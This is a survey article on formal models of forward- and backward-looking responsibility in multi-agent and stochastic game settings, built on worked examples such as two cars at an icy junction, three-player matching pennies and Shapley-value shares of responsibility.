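# Forward-looking responsibility in multi-agent systems and Markov decision models

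## What does it mean to be responsible for something that has not happened?

Forward-looking responsibility is the responsibility an agent has for an outcome that has not happened and may never happen. The agent can be a driver, a company, a robot or a piece of software, so long as it chooses between actions. The outcome is usually something bad, such as a crash. The better-known backward-looking responsibility concerns who is to blame after something has gone wrong. Philosophers have long studied both, and over the past two decades computer scientists have also defined them mathematically for settings where several agents act at the same time and chance partly determines the result.

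Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use an example small enough to work out by hand. Two self-driving cars approach an uncontrolled junction in the snow, the first from the east and the second from the south. Each can brake or keep going, and each would like to save time. Braking may fail on the ice: the first car slides through with probability 0.2, the second with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops. That makes four cases, with these chances of a crash:

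| | Second car brakes | Second car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| First car brakes | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| First car keeps going | 0.6 | 1 |

The 0.12 is the chance that both cars brake and both slide (0.2 × 0.6), so a crash is possible even when both cars brake.

It makes sense to call the first car responsible for avoiding a crash even though no crash has happened, and this can mean at least four things. The car, or the firm that runs it, may have a duty to avoid the crash. It may have the power to prevent the crash. Its plan may be one that could leave it to blame. Or its way of driving may carry a certain amount of responsibility on average, expressed as a number.

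### The junction as a model

The junction example already has the parts of the models that computer scientists use to define responsibility. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and here there are three: both cars approaching, crashed, and safely past. The *actions* are to brake and to keep going. Because both cars act at once and the ice makes the result uncertain, the example is a *concurrent stochastic game*. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a list of actions for each agent in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of every next state for every combination of actions. The table above gives that rule for the state in which both cars are approaching, the only one where the agents still have a choice.

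A *strategy* specifies what an agent does in each state. The choice can be random, so an agent might brake nine times out of ten. In Mu and Najib's model, a strategy depends only on the current state, not on how the agents reached it. A *strategy profile* consists of one strategy for each agent. A *plan*, unlike a strategy, is a fixed list of actions, such as "keep going, then brake", that the agent carries out no matter what happens.

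Now suppose that the second car brakes half the time, and that the first car knows this. The first car can treat the second car's behaviour as chance, so it faces a *Markov decision process*, a model with a single decision-maker in which the current state and the action determine the probability of each next state. If the first car brakes, it crashes with probability 0.16, halfway between 0.12 and 0.2. If it keeps going, it crashes with probability 0.8. Mu and Najib use the same step in their calculations. They hold the strategies of some agents fixed, treat all the others as one decision-maker, and find the lowest probability of the outcome that this decision-maker can achieve.

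The last ingredient is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the model counts outcomes. It hardly matters at a single crossing, because a car has no more decisions to make once it has crashed or got past. But it makes a great deal of difference when the same two cars meet at the same icy junction every morning. If both brake every time, the chance of a crash on any one morning is 0.12, and the chance of at least one crash in ten mornings is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 per cent.

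### A duty, and the power to carry it out

In philosophy, forward-looking responsibility usually means a duty. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) define it as an obligation to see to it that something is the case, judged from a time when it has not yet come about. They adopt the philosopher Robert Goodin's account of "seeing to it", in which the agent confirms that a process is under way that will produce the result, checks now and then that the process still works, and steps in when it does not. Their example is the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for the safety of the passengers. She has to see to it that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and maintains them. She cannot prevent every storm or terrorist attack, and is not expected to, so passengers may come to harm even though she has done everything her responsibility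 required.

So this duty presupposes only limited control. Van de Poel and Sand require only that the agent be able to secure the result "under normal circumstances". They require even less for duties that people take on themselves. A resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood may take responsibility for its safety before she has any say over speed limits or traffic lights. She may then try to gain that say, perhaps by running for the city council, though she may not succeed.

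The duty sense also appears in writing about AI. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats prospective responsibility as an obligation, attached to a role, to guard against the harms one's activities impose on others. On that view, responsibility after the fact, and therefore blame, depends on what the person was supposed to guard against beforehand.

In *Towards a Formalization of Responsibility*, de Lima, Royakkers and Dignum (2008) state this link between duty and blame as a theorem. In their example, Alice works in a finance department, and her director makes her responsible for keeping every account positive. On Tuesday one account holds 10,000 euros and another holds 50, and the company will spend 5,000 from the second account that day or the next. Alice puts off the transfer until Wednesday, but the company spends the money on Tuesday, and the director tells her that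 she is responsible for the negative balance. "Responsible" first meant that Alice had an obligation and now means that she is to blame. In the formal version, an agent is forward-looking responsible for a result if it is obliged to bring the result about and has a strategy that does so whatever the other agents do. If it then follows a strategy that leads to failure, it is backward-looking responsible.

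The ability half of de Lima and colleagues' definition requires a strategy that guarantees the outcome. No strategy guarantees a safe crossing on the ice, even if the two cars act as one, so under this definition nobody at the junction is forward-looking responsible for avoiding the crash. That seems wrong in a world where roads can be icy. Van de Poel and Sand's weaker condition gives a better answer. Under their condition, the firm behind each car has a duty to fit decent tyres and to program the car to slow down in snow, and a crash between two braking cars does not by itself show that either firm has failed in that duty.

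Other definitions require only the ability to prevent an outcome, not an obligation to do so. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) calls a group of agents forward responsible for an outcome if the group can guarantee that it does not happen and no smaller part of the group can. At the icy junction, no group qualifies. In a variant that Mu and Najib mention, the second car's brakes never fail, so it can always stop and qualifies alone.

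The second car has forward responsibility whether or not it then brakes. Baier and colleagues assess this kind of responsibility by looking at the whole game, with all the courses it could take, before anyone has moved. An agent may later give up its power to prevent a crash, say by approaching too fast for any brakes to help, but that does not change what it could have done from the start. This assessment helps a designer decide where to put the good brakes, but it is little help to the second car, which already has them and is deciding whether to use them, because its forward responsibility is the same under both actions.

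### What a plan or a strategy could bring

Alice's decision to wait was a gamble. If the company had spent the money on Wednesday after her transfer, nobody would have complained. On Tuesday morning, she needed a way to see that waiting could end in blame and that transferring the money at once could not.

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) says that an agent *anticipates* responsibility under a plan if it would turn out to be responsible in at least one future that is possible given what it knows and what the others might do. The paper's example is also a junction, but without ice, where two cars collide if they move at the same moment. The model has no probabilities, but it allows an agent to be unsure of the starting state. The ice can be represented as uncertainty of this kind, where the first car does not know whether its own brakes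 or the other car's would hold today.

Parker and colleagues call an agent passively responsible for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while everything else stayed the same. If the first car plans to keep going, there is a possible future in which the second car also keeps going and they crash, even though the first car's brakes would have held. Braking would have prevented that crash, so the first car would be passively responsible for it, and under this plan the car anticipates responsibility. If it plans to brake instead, it can crash only if it slides, and in that case keeping going would have ended in the same crash. The car is then not passively responsible in any possible future, so it does not anticipate responsibility.

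Whether an agent is responsible depends largely on what "could have prevented" means. Parker and colleagues hold the other agents' actions fixed and ask whether a different action by the agent would have prevented the outcome. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) uses a stricter reading, common in the same literature, which requires the agent to have had a strategy that prevents the outcome no matter what the others do. Under that reading, the first car would not be responsible even when it drives straight on, because its brakes might fail while the second car keeps going.

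De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) give a practical reason for looking ahead in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*. An agent that foresees its own responsibility and that of others can avoid exposing itself and them to blame and sanctions. But if a model represents only whether an outcome is possible, a future with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one that is nearly certain. Parker and colleagues concede that it would be more intuitive to ask whether the outcome was reasonably likely, but a model without probabilities cannot express this.

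The remaining meaning takes probabilities into account. It goes back to *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004), which treats responsibility as a matter of degree. A voter in an election won by 11 votes to 0 is less responsible for the result than a voter in one won by 6 to 5. The paper defines an agent's degree of blame as its *expected* degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the agent thinks it may be in. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2024) brings degrees of responsibility into concurrent stochastic games, where an agent can weigh its expected responsibility against its expected reward.

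Mu and Najib's later paper does this with a different measure. They call it backward responsibility because it measures how much each agent contributed to the chance of the outcome under a given strategy profile. The outcome need not have happened, so an agent can calculate its responsibility before it sets off. In their model, each agent's utility is its payoff minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ sets the weight given to responsibility. The degree depends on the strategies, so the first car's degree is 0.64 when neither car brakes and zero when both do.

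Researchers label these concepts inconsistently. Van de Poel and Sand would not count anticipated responsibility as forward-looking, because asking whether an agent would be to blame if something happened means imagining oneself after the event and looking back. Parker and colleagues agree, and describe their subject as backward-looking responsibility that an agent anticipates. De Giacomo and colleagues, surveying the formal work, find it "rather fragmented" and attribute this partly to the many meanings of "responsibility". In substance, forward responsibility is the same whatever the agent decides to do, while anticipated responsibility and the expected degree vary with the plan or strategy, so an agent can use them to compare its options.

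### Sharing out a total

When several agents together raise the chance of a bad outcome, assigning each a degree of responsibility requires a rule for dividing the increase among them. Baier and colleagues, like Mu and Najib, use the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it together.

Suppose two crews grit the roads around the junction. Crew A alone would treat 10 kilometres in a night and crew B alone 30. Together they manage 60, because one can plough while the other spreads salt. How much of the 60 should each crew get credit for? Imagine that the crews arrive one after the other, and credit each with what it adds on arrival. If A comes first, it adds 10 and B adds the remaining 50. If B comes first, it adds 30 and A adds 30. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

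- crew A: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20
- crew B: (50 + 30) / 2 = 40

The shares add up to 60. The average is over six orders for three players and n! orders for n players. Published formulas usually group the orders by which players arrive before a given player. Each possible group of j earlier players gets the weight j!(n − j − 1)!/n!, which is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those players arrive before the given player.

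To measure responsibility this way, the kilometres must be replaced with another quantity. Mu and Najib use the probability of the outcome when a group keeps to its strategies and everyone else does their best to prevent that outcome. The arithmetic is the same as for the crews, except that the value of the empty group need not be zero. At the junction, for example, a risk of 0.12 remains when both cars do their best. The Shapley value has attractive properties, such as giving equal shares to players who contribute equally and nothing to a player who adds nothing, but using it is still a choice. Baier and colleagues say they chose it because it is familiar and regarded as the canonical rule, and Mu and Najib do not present their measure as the definitive account of responsibility.

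### A limit to plan by

An agent can also be responsible for having risked a harm that did not happen, which is easy to confuse with the other kinds of responsibility. Suppose the first car keeps going while the second brakes and, with luck, stops. On most definitions nobody is responsible, because there was no crash. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, argue that this is too lenient. The first car ran a risk of 0.6 when braking would have reduced it to 0.12, and on their approach the risk itself can be the bad outcome. They compare it with leaving a gun where a child can reach it. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* similarly considers outcomes whose probability is unacceptably high. In both cases the judgement is backward-looking, since the agent has already acted and created the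 risk.

Their examples also show how hard it is to say how much risk is too much. A medical adviser can choose between three treatments, which leave the patient with a 55, 30 or 10 per cent chance of dying, compared with 60 per cent without treatment. No choice makes survival certain, yet an adviser who picks the first treatment bears some responsibility. This suggests that an agent is responsible for not taking the safest option. Under that rule, however, a car on a motorway is blameless only if it pulls over and parks, which reduces the risk of an accident from 0.001 per cent to zero. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore add a second notion, under which an agent is responsible only if it increases the existing risk, so a car is responsible if it speeds up but not if it holds its speed.

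An agent acting in such a world can rarely rule out every bad outcome, but it may be able to plan so that its later responsibility for bad outcomes stays within a limit. If the limit is zero, the agent accepts only plans under which no possible future leaves it responsible. If the limit is positive, the agent accepts any strategy whose expected degree of responsibility stays below that limit, much as a driver accepts a little risk to get somewhere. Either limit has to hold over the whole horizon, while other agents do things the planner cannot foresee, and perhaps also when the agent delegates part of the work.

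Staying within such a limit would not make the roads safe. The car that brakes every morning never becomes passively responsible for a crash, because it cannot choose to stay at home and none of its other actions would help when it slides. Even if both cars brake every morning, they have a 72 per cent chance of crashing within ten mornings.

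## Who has the power to prevent an outcome, and how is it shared?

Forward responsibility is based on what a group of agents can guarantee, which depends on the order in which they move and what each knows when it moves. Baier and colleagues therefore use *extensive-form games*, which represent both.

An extensive-form game is a finite tree. At each branching point, either a player chooses the next branch or chance ("Nature") determines it with fixed probabilities. A path from the root to a leaf is a *play*, one complete course of events, and a label on the leaf records whether the outcome happened. An *information set* contains branching points that a player cannot tell apart, so the player's strategy must be the same at all of them.

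A tree can represent simultaneous moves. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and the outcome to avoid is a mismatch. One player has to come first in the tree, but the second player's two branching points, after heads and after tails, lie in the same information set, so moving second brings no advantage.

### What a group can guarantee

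To test whether a group is forward responsible, Baier and colleagues turn the game into a two-player game in which one player makes all the group's choices and the other makes everyone else's. When a member of the group learns something on its turn, the whole group knows it from then on. The group also remembers all its own moves. A game has *perfect recall* if no player ever forgets what it knew or did, and Baier and colleagues split the information sets just finely enough for the group to have it. The group is forward responsible if it has a strategy that prevents the outcome in every possible play, and no smaller part of the group has such a strategy.

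Their running example is matching pennies with three players. Player 1 first chooses between two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 choose heads or tails without seeing each other's choice. In mode B, Nature tosses a coin, and player 3 chooses a side after seeing the result. The outcome to avoid is again that the two sides differ.

No player can rule out a mismatch alone. Player 3 could copy the coin in mode B, but player 1 may choose mode A, where player 3 would have to guess. Players 1 and 3 can rule it out together if player 1 chooses mode B and player 3 copies the coin. Players 2 and 3 can also rule it out if they agree to choose heads in mode A and player 3 copies the coin in mode B. Players 1 and 2 cannot, because player 3 picks a side in both modes and may pick the wrong one.

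To divide responsibility among the three, Baier and colleagues give a group the value 1 if it contains a forward responsible group and 0 if it does not, and then take the Shapley value. In each order of joining, exactly one player turns a group that cannot prevent a mismatch into one that can:

| Order of joining | Player who makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 |
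| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

Player 3 makes the difference in four orders out of six, so its share is 2/3. Players 1 and 2 have 1/6 each.

### Looking back at a single play

Baier and colleagues also define responsibility after a play has ended in the outcome. A group has *strategic backward responsibility* if, at some point in the play, it could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome using only what it knew then. *Causal backward responsibility* drops the knowledge condition and requires only that the group could have avoided the outcome by playing differently, with the other players' strategies and Nature's moves held fixed. In both cases the group must again be as small as possible.

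If the players in ordinary matching pennies choose heads and tails, each has causal responsibility, since either could have matched the other. Neither has strategic responsibility alone, because neither knew what to match. In the three-player game, the shares are as follows:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic, after a mismatch in mode A | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
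| Strategic, after a mismatch in mode B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal, after a mismatch in mode A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

After a mismatch in mode B, player 3 bears all the responsibility because it saw the coin and chose the other side. The last row assumes that player 3 would have copied the coin in mode B, so player 1 could have prevented that row's mismatch by choosing mode B. Players 2 and 3 could each have prevented it by switching sides.

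The two backward notions, strategic and causal, can assign very different shares of responsibility. In one example, ten marksmen in a firing squad know that exactly one of their rifles holds a live bullet, but not which one. Only all ten together can guarantee that the prisoner lives, so each has a forward share of 1/10. If the prisoner dies, each also has a strategic share of 1/10, but the marksman with the live bullet has the whole causal share.

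### From single plays to the whole game

A theorem connects forward responsibility, which concerns the whole game, with strategic backward responsibility, which concerns one play. In a game with perfect recall, a group is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every play that ends in the outcome, and no smaller part of it does. So if the outcome is an accident, a group that could knowingly have prevented it in each play where it happens could also have ruled it out from the start.

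One direction of the proof is easy. If the group has a strategy that always avoids the outcome, then on any bad play it could have followed that strategy from the root. For the other direction, take the first information set on each bad play from which the group could still guarantee avoiding the outcome, and let the group follow a strategy that does so from there. These strategies could conflict if a play passed through two of the chosen sets, say I and later J. But a group with perfect recall remembers at J that it has been through I. Since it cannot tell the points of J apart, every play that reaches J must have come through I, so J was not the first suitable set on the bad play for which it was chosen. Hence no play passes through two chosen sets, and the strategies can be combined into one. Every bad play passes through a chosen set, and the group avoids the outcome from there, so the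 combined strategy always avoids it.

The proof also assumes that the group pools its knowledge. Suppose an intruder heads for one of two doors. One guard sees which door it is, but a second guard cannot, and the second guard has time to lock only one. For each door, the pair has a strategy that keeps out an intruder heading there. But unless the first guard can tell the second what she sees, no single strategy works for both doors, so the pair cannot guarantee from the start that the intruder will be kept out. Baier and colleagues use a game of this kind to show that the theorem fails without pooling.

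### How hard the calculation is

For a given group, all three kinds of responsibility are quick to check. Baier and colleagues assign the group a payoff of 1 for every play that avoids the outcome, then calculate the highest payoff the group can secure against an opponent who tries to minimize it. Known algorithms do this in time polynomial in the size of the tree. To check that the group is as small as possible, one only needs to repeat the calculation, leaving out one member at a time.

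An individual's share is harder to compute, because *n* players can form 2ⁿ groups. Deciding whether the share is above zero is in NP, since one can guess a group and quickly check that it can prevent the outcome with the player but not without them. Calculating the share is in #P, the class of problems that count how many such guesses succeed. The game tree can also be very large. With two players and two actions each, ten rounds produce 4¹⁰ (over a million) possible plays, even without chance events.

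### When everyone moves at once

Many researchers use a simpler model, the *concurrent game structure*, which is a concurrent stochastic game without random transitions. Bulling and Dastani's *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings* treats a group as responsible for an outcome if the group can avoid it. The group has a single step to do so and knows everything about the situation.

A later refinement allows several steps and also assigns a degree to groups that cannot prevent the outcome alone. A group's degree is its size divided by the size of the smallest group that contains it and can prevent the outcome in a given number of steps. For example, suppose three workers want to light a cold furnace that needs three units of fuel and then a spark, and each worker can fetch one unit per step. All three together can light it in two steps, two workers need three steps, and one worker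 needs four. A single worker therefore has degree 1/3 for two steps, 1/2 for three and 1 for four, so each worker has less power when the deadline is shorter.

For a single agent, this degree is one divided by the size of the smallest preventing group it belongs to. In three-player matching pennies, every player would get 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both preventing pairs and the others to one each. Baier and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it accounts for every group to which a player makes a difference.

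Agents often have to act without knowing exactly what state they are in. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the murder of a king. Four community leaders carry pills: N has 1 gram of poison, E has 3 grams of poison, W has 3 grams of antidote and S has 5 grams of antidote. One gram of antidote neutralises one gram of poison, but a surplus of 4 grams of either is fatal. N and E reach the king's wine first, then W and S, and none of them sees what the others do. All four drop their pills into the wine, which leaves a surplus of 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

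Four minimal groups could have saved him: S with any one of the others, or N, E and W together. W and S, for instance, needed only to add W's antidote and withhold S's, which is safe however much poison is in the wine. The Shapley value gives S a share of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. Yazdanpanah and colleagues comment that agents with more power bear more responsibility, but power here is not measured by the size of the pill. N's 1 gram brings the same share as E's 3 because the two leaders are decisive in equally many groups.

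The members of these groups can agree on a plan beforehand, but each must then act only on what it knows itself. The two guards would therefore not be forward responsible at the start, although they would be under Baier and colleagues' definition. The right answer depends on whether the guards can communicate by radio while they act.

Baier and colleagues also object to how the 2019 definition of backward responsibility handles ignorance. It tests a group's strategy only from the states the history passed through, and not from other states the group could not tell apart from them. If the intruder gets in through the left door, the second guard alone is backward responsible, because "lock the left door" would have worked from that state, even though he had no way of knowing that. Under Baier and colleagues' definitions, he has causal responsibility, but the pair has strategic responsibility.

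Checking a group is also harder in the 2019 model. Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which means roughly that a fast algorithm would need repeated calls to a solver for NP problems. This result is not fully comparable with Baier and colleagues' polynomial time, because a tree lists every course of events separately and a concurrent game structure can be far smaller.

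### Having the power and being the cause

An agent that could have prevented an outcome did not necessarily cause it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss an old puzzle in which one enemy poisons the water in a traveller's canteen, a second enemy empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. Neither enemy alone could have saved him, so in their account the two form one responsible group and each bear half the responsibility. In an account based on actual causation, only the second enemy caused the death, because the traveller never drank the poison.

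Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, keep both causal and strategic responsibility and also combine them. They call a group causally responsible if every member made a move in some minimal chain of moves that was enough to produce the outcome. Doing nothing never counts as such a move. In their example, two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have stepped in does not. The outcome is the attempted murder.

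The killers as a pair are responsible in both senses. The waiter is a cause, but she could not have prevented the attempt, because one of the killers would have served the drink a moment later. The guard could have prevented it but did not cause it, so neither kind of responsibility implies the other. Karimian and colleagues leave open how to divide responsibility within a group and how to account for what its members know.

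The two approaches agree under a simpler notion of cause, the *but-for cause*, without which the outcome would not have happened. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) start from a causal model, a set of equations in which some variables determine others. They build a concurrent game structure from it by treating some of the variables as agents' choices. They show that a group's choice is a but-for cause exactly when the group had a strategy that would have changed the outcome while everyone else kept to the equations, and no smaller part of the group had one, as the definition of a cause requires. Baier and colleagues had already proved the same for causal backward responsibility in their trees.

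In Kerkhove and colleagues' example, the driver of a semi-autonomous car is not paying attention when there is an obstacle on the road. A detection system signals the obstacle, the driving assistant brakes, and the car avoids a collision. The detection system and the assistant are both but-for causes of avoiding the collision. But the detection system has no forward responsibility for a collision, because the assistant could ignore its signal. The driver and the assistant each have forward responsibility individually, since either can stop the car by braking. The detection system's signal helped prevent the collision only because the assistant behaves as its equation prescribes, and forward responsibility does not depend on how the other agents are likely to behave.

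More refined definitions of cause are harder to match with strategies. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Under the best-known definition, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, only Suzy's throw is a cause. This follows from comparing what happened with a situation in which Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and Billy's rock still fails to hit the bottle. Baier and colleagues object that a rock's failure to hit is nobody's choice, and they hold both throwers equally responsible. They argue that if two assassins fire at the same moment, nobody would excuse the one whose bullet arrived second. Kerkhove and colleagues extend their result to Halpern and Pearl's definition, but the extension requires knowing first which facts to hold fixed in the comparison.

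Their models also leave out probability. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, calls this a limitation and expects that adding probability will be difficult, partly because many probabilistic causal models have variables with infinitely many values.

### Shares for places and moments

The same method can assign responsibility to parts of a system that are not agents in the ordinary sense. In *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024) use a *transition system*, a graph of states with arrows for the possible steps, and let each "actor" control a set of states. In one example, three people operate the switches outside a railway station and must keep a train from reaching a closed platform. Alice can do this alone, but Bob and Charlie can do it only together. Alice's share of the responsibility is 2/3, and Bob and Charlie have 1/6 each.

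An actor can also be an hour of the day. In one example, Ada is driving from Malmö to Västerås without knowing the way, and Rebeca, who knows it, wants to sleep. The outcome to avoid is a late arrival, and the system's states include the time and place. Only the hours starting at 8, 9, 10 and 13 o'clock have positive forward responsibility, so Rebeca can sleep during the other hours.

Alice has the same share as player 3 in matching pennies, but she can prevent the harm alone, and the others can prevent it without her. Player 3 cannot prevent the outcome alone, and the others cannot prevent it without player 3. To know whether a system can survive the loss of one component, a designer therefore needs the list of groups that can prevent the outcome as well as the shares.

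*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for a particular failure among individual states. To test a group of states, it allows their steps to change and keeps the step taken at every other state on the failed run. States that the run never visited are treated as either helping to avoid the failure (the optimistic version) or helping to cause it (the pessimistic version). In a small example, a run passes through states 0, 2 and 4 and then fails. Changing the step at state 4 makes no difference, because every step from it leads to failure, but changing the step at state 2 lets the system turn back and circle safely forever.

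When the specification is never to reach a bad state, computing the optimistic shares takes polynomial time, but even deciding whether a pessimistic or forward share is positive is NP-complete. The main obstacle is the number of actors, since the naive method takes time exponential in that number but polynomial in the number of states. The calculation can therefore be feasible for a large system with few actors.

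### How an agent could lower its share

A designer may tell an agent to keep its forward responsibility low, but the agent's actions within a fixed game don't affect its share. The share changes only if the game changes.

Player 3 could change the game by refusing to look at the coin in mode B. Players 1 and 3 could then no longer rule out a mismatch together, nor could players 2 and 3. Only all three together could, by using mode A and agreeing on a side, so each would have a share of 1/3. By making itself less useful, player 3 would halve its own share of responsibility and double the shares of players 1 and 2, although they did nothing.

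A player can also lower its share by giving power to others. Suppose player 3 gives player 1 a button that cancels the game. Player 1 can then prevent a mismatch alone, players 2 and 3 can still prevent one together, and player 3's share falls from 2/3 to 1/6, even though the harm is now easier to prevent. These figures follow from the definitions in Baier and colleagues' paper but do not appear in it. A low share is therefore a poor target for an agent, which can reach it either by helping others prevent harm or by looking away and losing its own power to prevent it.

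An agent that can prevent the harm alone remains forward responsible no matter how much power the other agents gain, unless the harm becomes impossible or the agent gives up its own power.

### When nobody can be certain

Forward responsibility requires that a group can prevent the outcome with certainty. No group can do this at the icy junction, so both cars' shares are zero. Baier and colleagues accept such gaps in responsibility as intended, which is reasonable in a game without chance, because an outcome that all the players together cannot prevent was going to happen anyway. With chance, the gap also appears when the players can make the outcome less likely, as here, where the two cars can reduce the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.12.

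The same gap appears in assigning blame. Suppose both cars keep going and crash. They have no strategic backward responsibility, individually or jointly, because at no point could they have guaranteed a safe crossing. Whether they have causal responsibility depends on which of two trees the modeller draws, even though both trees describe the same junction with the same probabilities. If Nature settles at the start whether each car's brakes would hold, and they would have, then each car could have prevented the crash and is causally responsible. If Nature decides only after a car brakes, the play contains no such decision to hold fixed, so braking might still have failed and neither car is causally responsible.

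A small change in probability can also change the shares a lot. The second car has a forward share of 1 if its brakes never fail, but a share of 0 if they fail once in a million times.

An obvious fix is to replace "never" with a tolerated level of risk. If the tolerated risk of a crash is 0.2, the first car qualifies alone, because braking keeps the risk within that level whatever the second car does. At 0.15 only the two cars together qualify, and at 0.1 nobody does. This would need no extra computation, because Baier and colleagues' algorithm already finds the highest probability a group can guarantee of avoiding the outcome, then checks whether it equals 1. Somebody would still have to choose the level, and at this junction that choice determines which car is responsible.

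## Can an agent choose a plan that will not leave it responsible?

An agent's anticipated responsibility depends on its plan, so the agent can look for a plan that carries none. Parker and colleagues prove several theorems about when this search succeeds, and how much these theorems guarantee depends on the details of the model.

### Plans and possible futures

In the model, a state is a list of the basic facts that are true at one moment, such as "the second car has crossed". For each agent and action, a rule gives the conditions under which the action makes a fact true or false. These conditions can refer to what other agents are doing at the same moment. Every agent can also choose to do nothing, an action called Skip.

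An agent knows these rules. It considers a set of starting states possible, and this set always includes the true one. It knows nothing about the other agents' intentions, so it treats every plan they could follow as possible. A starting state and a plan for each agent together determine a single course of events, called a *history*.

Outcomes are formulas in *linear temporal logic over finite traces*, which adds the time operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. "Eventually collision" is true of any history that contains a collision. Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, describe a childcare robot that shares out toys. They use "always" to forbid anyone from taking another's toy at any point, and combine two operators in "eventually always" to require that the two children end up with equally many toys.

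### Three kinds of responsibility for a history

In the earlier example of the junction without ice, each car can either move or skip at each step. A car that moves gets across, unless the other car has not yet crossed and moves at the same step. In that case they collide and neither can go any further.

An agent is *actively responsible* for an outcome if its plan guarantees the outcome whatever the other agents do, and some other combination of plans would have avoided it. A car that skips at every step is actively responsible for not crossing. No agent is actively responsible for the sunrise, because no combination of plans would avoid it.

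An agent is *passively responsible* for an outcome if it let the outcome happen but could have prevented it, with the other agents' plans held fixed. If both cars move at the first step and collide, each is passively responsible because it could have waited. Neither is actively responsible, because its move would not have led to a collision if the other car had waited.

Now suppose three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. None is actively responsible, because the other two could have stopped. None is passively responsible either, because the car would have gone over without him. To avoid concluding that nobody is responsible, Parker and colleagues adopt a third notion from the philosophers Braham and van Hees. An agent is *contributively responsible* if it belongs to a group whose actions were enough to guarantee the outcome, but would not have been enough without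 that agent's. Any two of the men form such a group, so all three are responsible.

Contributive responsibility never leaves a gap, because at least one agent is responsible for any avoidable outcome that happens. The actions of all the agents together were enough to guarantee the outcome, but since it was avoidable, it was not guaranteed before any agent's actions were fixed. If we remove agents from the full group one at a time, at some point the remaining agents' actions are no longer enough, and the agent just removed is contributively responsible.

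Parker and colleagues also define an "agentive" version of each notion, which requires the agent to have known what it was doing. For active responsibility, the plan must guarantee the outcome from every starting state the agent considers possible, not only the true one. The requirement adds nothing to the other two notions, since the agent already considered the actual history possible.

### From a history to a plan

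An agent *anticipates* one of these kinds of responsibility if it would bear that responsibility in at least one possible case. A case consists of a starting state that the agent considers possible and a plan for each of the other agents.

Each man at the cliff anticipates passive responsibility before he starts to push. He will bear none if all three push, but one of the others may hold back, which would make his own push decisive. By the same reasoning, any agent anticipates contributive responsibility exactly when it anticipates passive responsibility. Suppose a group's actions are enough to ensure the outcome only if the agent is in the group. Then the agents outside the group have plans under which the agent could prevent the outcome by acting differently. If they follow those plans and the agent keeps to its own, the outcome happens and the agent is passively responsible. An agent choosing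 a plan therefore needs to check only for passive responsibility.

An agent could compare plans by their best or worst possible results instead of by responsibility. Grandi and colleagues show that these comparisons can fail to distinguish plans that clearly differ. If any of several agents can empty a bin, the best case is an empty bin whether or not a particular agent helps. In the toy example, the children can block the robot's moves and take toys themselves, so the worst case is equally bad whatever the robot does. Comparing plans by responsibility distinguishes them in both examples. An agent that leaves the bin alone anticipates passive responsibility for a full bin, and the robot anticipates responsibility for a theft only if its own plan includes one.

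### What the theorems promise

The first theorem is that every agent has a plan under which it does not anticipate agentive active responsibility for a given bad outcome. The proof has two cases. If the outcome happens in every possible history, it is unavoidable, so nobody is responsible for it. If the outcome is absent from some history, the agent can follow its own part of that history, so its plan does not guarantee the outcome.

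Parker and colleagues suggest that this could be a step towards provably safe planning agents, but it is a very small one, because a plan passes the test if it leaves at least one possible future in which the harm does not happen. A plan to drive into the junction at the first opportunity passes, because the other car might wait.

The theorem also fails without the word "agentive". Suppose a bomb has a red wire and a blue wire. Cutting one disarms it, and cutting the other or waiting sets it off. If the agent does not know which wire disarms the bomb, every plan guarantees an explosion from at least one of the two possible starting states, so every plan carries anticipated active responsibility in the plain causal sense. Cutting either wire carries none in the agentive sense, because neither choice guarantees an explosion from both states.

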